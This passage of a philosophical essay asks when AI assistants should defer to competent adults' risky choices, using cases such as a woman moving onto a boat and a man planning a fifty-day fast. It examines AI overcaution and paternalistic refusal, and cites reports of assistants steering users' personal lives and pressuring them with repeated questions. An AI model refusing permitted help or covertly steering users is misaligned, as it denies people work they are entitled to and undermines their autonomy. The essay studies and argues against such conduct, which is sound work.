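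According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Creel and Hellman argue that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if the decisions are accurate overall. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) provides some evidence that sharing components can lead different systems to fail the same people. In tests on standard fairness datasets, systems that shared training data were reliably more likely to do this. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended on how developers had adapted it. So two assistants built on the same model would not necessarily both turn Ruth away.

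Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that when several employers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions taken together can get worse, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any single employer. This result does not carry over directly to Ruth's case, because employers compete for the same applicants, while Ruth's move does not use up anyone else's chance to live on a boat.

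*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes systemic exclusion more likely. But it accepts that a variety of algorithms supports more exploration and learning than a single algorithm that is only about as good as each of them. This argument about information fits private choices better than the one about exclusion, because Ruth can still buy her boat if every assistant refuses to help her. But if assistants discouraged everyone from living afloat, fewer people would try it, and people and assistants would have less evidence about how such lives turn out.

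The capacity test can repeat mistakes too. An assistant that takes religious talk as a sign of mania will repeatedly question devout users, and one that rewards fluency will keep doubting people who write in a second language. These mistakes could be worse than a prejudice against boats, because other institutions may already misjudge the same people. But the capacity test gives each user a chance to correct the assistant by answering its questions. Under the success test, good answers don't help Ruth unless they change the assistant's opinion of her plan. The risk of repeated mistakes is therefore a modest reason to prefer the capacity test, and a stronger reason to keep the consequences of either test small.

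### Opacity respect

Even a perfectly accurate capacity test could be objectionable if an assistant used it to rank people, for instance by placing Ruth below her more able neighbour. The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks that treating people as equals requires "opacity respect", which means not examining how able people are relative to one another once they are above the threshold.

Carter's explanation of equality relies on what philosophers call a range property, which a person has fully if she falls anywhere within a range. A house near the edge of a city is as much in the city as one at its centre. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) argues that a person's status should depend on having the range property and not directly on the underlying abilities, which differ in degree. He accepts that people differ in these abilities but argues that there are moral reasons not to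 base their status on the differences. Applied to Ruth, this would mean that her neighbour's better score gives him no stronger claim to an assistant's deference.

It is less clear that an assistant owes anyone this kind of respect. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, answers the objection that his view would absurdly forbid everyday assessments of other people, such as deciding which friend to ask about a mortgage. He distinguishes two versions of his view. In the first, only the state owes citizens opacity respect. In the second, individuals also owe it to one another for their basic capacities as agents, and the state owes it for some further capacities too.

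On the first version, a private company's assistant could rank its users, though a benefits office's assistant perhaps could not. On the second, the company's assistant should not rank users' basic capacities either, if the duties of individuals extend to assistants or to the companies that run them. An assistant used by millions of people resembles a public institution in that it applies the same rules to everyone and few users know how it works. That is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard than a friend, but Carter's distinction does not settle whether to do so.

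A critic might also say that opacity respect forbids the capacity test itself, since the assistant has to assess Ruth's abilities to tell whether she is above the threshold. The five-step procedure partly avoids this problem because the assistant presumes that she is competent and looks further only when something prompts it to. Once she passes, the assistant should not keep a score to use against her next request. It may still notice that she has misunderstood a figure and explain it again, because that helps her decide and doesn't lower her standing.

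Bennett, in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, applies Carter's idea to offenders and argues that coercive interventions on their brains violate the respect they are owed. If even people convicted of crimes are owed this respect, a competent adult should be too. The comparison with an assistant is loose, because covert steering is much milder than altering someone's brain, but both are attempts to change a person's behaviour without giving her reasons.

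Opacity respect limits how an assistant may use the capacity test, but it does not by itself rule out the success test. An assistant could rate Ruth's plan without ranking her abilities. It would conflict with Carter's view only if it then treated her as having a lower status because her plan scored badly.

### Disasters, later selves and refusals

Martin, a healthy forty-year-old, wants to go fifty days without food, alone in a remote cabin, to see whether he can. He asks an AI assistant for a fasting schedule. He accurately describes the danger to his heart, says which warning signs would make him stop, and admits that he might notice them too late. He therefore passes the capacity test. A defender of the success test will say that an assistant makes a mistake if it helps a man towards a pointless death because he reasons well about it.

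Some disasters of this kind show only that the test was too shallow. Donna passed the hospital's assessment, but a longer conversation might have shown that she could not imagine any future worth having. An assistant could reasonably question Martin for longer than Ruth. But it would be cheating to insist that every disastrous choice conceals an inability, since that would bring back the success test. If Martin's answers stay good, a defender of the capacity test has to admit that the decision is his. Fogal and Schwan, who are willing to accept paternalism, similarly think that once a decision is autonomous enough, the reason to respect it may be decisive for practical purposes. The objection leaves open whether the assistant must help Martin carry out his decision.

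Another argument concerns the user's later self. Hass remarks that respect for autonomy extends over time, and discusses a patient who wants to leave hospital during alcohol withdrawal. If doctors follow the patient's wishes today and he dies as a result, Hass finds it hard to see how they have respected his autonomy in a "durable" sense. Ruth at eighty could make a similar complaint, because she will have to live on the small pension but has no say in the decision now.

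But almost any large decision binds a later self. If Ruth stays in her job, she may resent at eighty that she never went to sea, and nobody would let an assistant overrule her for staying. An assistant that spoke for the later Ruth would also have to predict what she will think, which was hard even for Dax Cowart's doctors. Hass's example is persuasive in large part because withdrawal has impaired the patient's reasoning, so it doesn't show that a later self can overrule someone who is thinking clearly. Taken further, the argument would count against any refusal of life-saving treatment, including one by a dying patient who has thought about it for years.

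Concern for the later self is still a good reason to keep options open. An assistant could suggest that Ruth, who is fifty, rent out her flat for a year before selling it, which would protect her interests at eighty and still leave the decision to her now. If the assistant goes further and says that the older Ruth is so distinct that harming her is like harming someone else, it is no longer making a claim about Ruth's competence, because people can be competent to make a choice and still owe something to those it affects.

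The remaining argument for the success test is that an assistant's refusal doesn't coerce anyone. C's doctors would have had to sedate her, but an assistant that won't write Ruth's letter leaves her free to write it herself. Refusing whenever the assistant thinks a choice is bad might therefore seem harmless.

How harmless a refusal is depends on what else the person can do. Knutzen points out that people naturally describe refugees who spend decades in a camp as less autonomous, because they have so few valuable options. A person can lose options without anyone coercing her. For Ruth, one lost letter is a nuisance, but for a blind man who relies on an assistant to complete official forms, a refusal could come close to preventing him from acting on his choice. Zhang and colleagues also warn that needlessly restricting access to information and capability harms the people a model is meant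 to serve.

Refusing may not protect anyone either. Lee, citing earlier work, writes that overly restrictive replies encourage users to disengage or find ways round the restriction. If Ruth's assistant refuses to discuss the boat, she may ask a salesman instead, or tell the assistant next time that the boat is for a novel. She would then get worse advice about the risk that led to the refusal.

The argument is right that declining is less serious than force and needs less justification. But this does not support the success test, because it means the assistant does not need to find Ruth incompetent before declining. If declining does not violate her authority, the assistant can decline while acknowledging that she is able to decide.

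### A mixed policy

The arguments so far suggest a mixed policy. The assistant would decide whether to defer to the user's decision based on her ability. It would ask questions when serious harm was possible, and its view of what is good for her would shape its advice. With Ruth, it would ask about the pension because the loss would be large and permanent. If she understood the figures and could say what would change her mind, it might tell her it still thought the plan was a mistake, and then write the letter.

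*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) draws on Cass Sunstein's idea of soft paternalism to propose something similar for assistants that manage data from people's brains. Under this proposal, if a user wants to share his data with a company the assistant distrusts, the assistant should warn him or suggest a less invasive option, and go ahead if he shows genuine understanding. This seems to make the user prove that he understands, whereas the mixed policy presumes competence until there is evidence against it. The proposal also differs from the mixed policy in that it tests only for understanding, which Terence had.

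Lee complains that current methods for training assistants treat safety and autonomy as an either-or choice and leave the responses in between largely unspecified. The mixed policy specifies some of those responses, and it also has support in Knutzen's theory. Knutzen follows the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green in distinguishing the freedom that makes a person responsible, which is an ability, from the freedom of using that ability well. He suggests that the right to decide comes with the first, while people have reason to promote both, perhaps especially the second. An assistant could respect Ruth's ability by deferring to her and help her use it well by giving good advice. Knutzen leaves open who should promote these freedoms, and he has particular doubts about states doing so.

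One danger is that an assistant's advice could start to direct users' lives, even if it never refuses them anything. *Who's in Charge?* describes conversations, some more than 200 exchanges long, in which the assistant told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, careers and other personal matters. The users kept asking for its approval and often adopted its standards as their own. The problem of repetition applies to an assistant's opinions as much as to its refusals. It should therefore give candid advice once, with reasons that the user can dispute. When a user asks for permission, it could first ask what she thinks.

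An assistant can also pressure someone by asking questions. If it keeps asking Ruth about the pension until she gives up, it has steered her without refusing. A question is honest only if some answer would satisfy the asker, and the assistant should stop asking once it gets such an answer.

Under a fair version of the policy, the assistant would also ask questions based on how much harm a plan could cause, not how strange it is. Someone who takes on an enormous mortgage to buy an ordinary house may risk as much as Ruth does. If the assistant asks only Ruth to explain herself, it is penalizing her for being unusual.

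### Declining because of harm alone

Under the mixed policy as described, the assistant would write Martin's fasting schedule. Many people would want it to decline, and it can do so without questioning his competence. Similarly, a shopkeeper may think a customer entirely sane and still refuse to sell him equipment for a climb that she expects to kill him. She can tell him that it's his life, but she doesn't want a part in this.

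Refusing Martin because of the risk of grave harm differs from applying the success test, though one could object that either way the assistant refuses because it thinks he has chosen badly. The two might produce the same refusal for Martin, but the success test would also count Ruth as incompetent for an ordinary mistake, while this ground covers only grave harm. Refusing on this ground also does not imply that Martin is incompetent, so the assistant has no reason to doubt his judgement when he next asks about his mortgage, to hide facts from him or to steer him. The assistant should tell him plainly that it is declining because of the danger, and not invent a doubt about his state of mind.

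The comparison with the shopkeeper has weaknesses. She has a conscience and a life of her own, and she may suffer for having helped. It is uncertain whether an assistant has anything like this. The company that runs the assistant might reasonably not want its product to contribute to a death, but its scruples apply to every user at once, whereas ten shopkeepers in a town would each decide for themselves. An assistant's grounds for declining should therefore probably be narrower than a shopkeeper's.

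Declining to help can also make things worse. The retiree preparing for the Southern Ocean will be safer with a good list of supplies, so if she means to sail anyway, concern for her is a reason to help. Martin's fasting schedule is different because it is the dangerous part and might make the fast seem safer than it is. The assistant could decline to write the schedule and still tell him which symptoms need urgent treatment and that he should not be alone.

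An assistant can therefore be justified in declining because of grave harm, without finding the person incompetent, if the harm is likely, its help would add to the harm and it is open about its reason. The assistant must still judge what is bad for Martin, so the argument from fallibility applies here too. But the argument has less force, because it takes much less insight to see that starvation is bad for a healthy man than to say whether Ruth should live on a boat.

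### Asking only what the user endorses

An assistant could use a formal test, checking only whether Ruth stands by her plan on reflection, free of pressure and deception. It would then not have to judge which reasons are real. A conversation is a good way to carry out this test.

Knutzen rejects formal views but grants that they capture part of what respect requires. In his example, an unconscious Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion to survive, and her doctors know that she would refuse it. They have powerful reasons to honour her wishes. Those reasons would be much weaker if she had only dabbled in the religion for a couple of weeks, or if someone had brainwashed her. Her wishes would be the same in each case, so the strength of the reasons must depend on how far those wishes are really hers.

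He doubts that this can support a strong right against interference. People's welfare matters a great deal, and the fact that a ruinous choice is authentically someone's own seems too little to outweigh it. He also finds it puzzling that a person could be fully responsible for choosing something if she could not notice anything that made it worth choosing or avoiding. A formal theorist could answer that people should be left alone even when they are not responsible in this demanding sense, but would then need another explanation of why adults have this protection and young children do not.

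A formal test would work well for Ruth and badly for the man giving away his savings. He might truthfully say that he has always believed in generosity, and the test would not reveal that he cannot understand that he needs money for rent.

### Dropping the threshold

Fogal and Schwan propose, more radically, that medicine stop asking whether a patient has decision-making capacity. They argue from two invented patients, Hansel and Gretel. Both are forty, have a history of moderate paranoia and mania, and are in hospital with an infected toe that has caused sepsis. Both refuse amputation, partly because paranoia makes them distrust their doctors and partly because they dislike the idea of losing a toe. Their decisions are equally complicated and their abilities are identical. But Hansel also has diabetes and lung disease, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, while another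 bout in Gretel would be treatable.

Fogal and Schwan think that doctors should overrule Hansel and accept Gretel's refusal. The usual approach can deliver this result by requiring more ability when the risk is higher, so that Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. They see three problems with this:

- **It does not measure autonomy.** Higher stakes do not make Hansel's refusal any less his own. Stakes can matter indirectly, as for a poker player who compulsively folds whenever the bets are large, but nothing like this distinguishes Hansel from Gretel.
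- **It hides paternalism.** Doctors overrule Hansel for his own good, but they describe him as someone whose autonomy is not at issue.
- **It cannot justify the decision.** The doctors have already weighed his welfare against his autonomy in deciding that he lacks capacity, so his lack of capacity is their conclusion and not a reason for it.

A fixed threshold would not solve the problem with the usual approach, because Hansel and Gretel would either both pass or both fail. A threshold low enough to let Gretel refuse would also let Hansel die, and one high enough to protect Hansel would override Gretel's refusal even though her risk is much smaller.

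Fogal and Schwan would instead measure how autonomous a decision is and weigh that openly against other considerations, including the patient's values and welfare, the harm that treatment would impose, and fairness. Suppose Hansel's and Gretel's refusals each score five out of ten for autonomy, and the net case for amputation has a weight of eight for Hansel and two for Gretel. Doctors would overrule Hansel and defer to Gretel, and they would record that they had overruled Hansel's partly autonomous decision in order to save his life. Fogal and Schwan still allow for a threshold, which most adults could reach, above which a decision might stand regardless of the other considerations.

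One could instead say that both patients lack capacity because paranoia stops them from taking in what their doctors say, but that overriding them still needs a good reason. Saving Hansel's life is a good reason, but sparing Gretel a treatable illness may not be, since doctors would have to cut off her toe while she resisted. Fogal and Schwan would reply that amputation is in Gretel's interest overall, so if her refusal carried no weight of its own, it would be hard to explain why doctors should accept it. That is a fair point if forced surgery would leave her better off. It seems more natural to say that her refusal counts for something even though her judgement is impaired.

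An assistant could adopt much of this, since it has less need than a hospital to judge someone either competent or incompetent. If Ruth only partly understood the pension scheme, the assistant might help her look for moorings at once but ask her to speak to a pension adviser before it drafted the resignation letter. It could explain that the loss would be permanent and that it was not sure it had made the figures clear. This would be more honest and more useful to her than pronouncing her incompetent.

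The difficulty is in measuring autonomy. Fogal and Schwan want a measure that researchers have validated, ideally with a psychiatrist or psychologist applying it in hard cases, and they leave its development to future work. An assistant would have to estimate degrees of autonomy from a few typed messages. It would also have to weigh the user's welfare whenever she fell below the upper threshold, which exposes her to its mistakes about what is good for her. Christman's sliding scale would return for users below that threshold, and those with weaker judgement would get less deference. Opacity respect would protect only users above the threshold, so it would be important to set that threshold low enough to include nearly everyone.

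This proposal and the mixed policy give similar results for Martin, and for Ruth at her most lucid, once the mixed policy allows the assistant to decline because of grave harm. They differ over users whose ability is only partial. Under the mixed policy, the assistant has to decide whether such a user has enough ability before it knows whether to defer. Fogal and Schwan would let it help the user with a small risk and hesitate over a large one. The drawback is that the assistant's view of the user's welfare becomes part of the decision.
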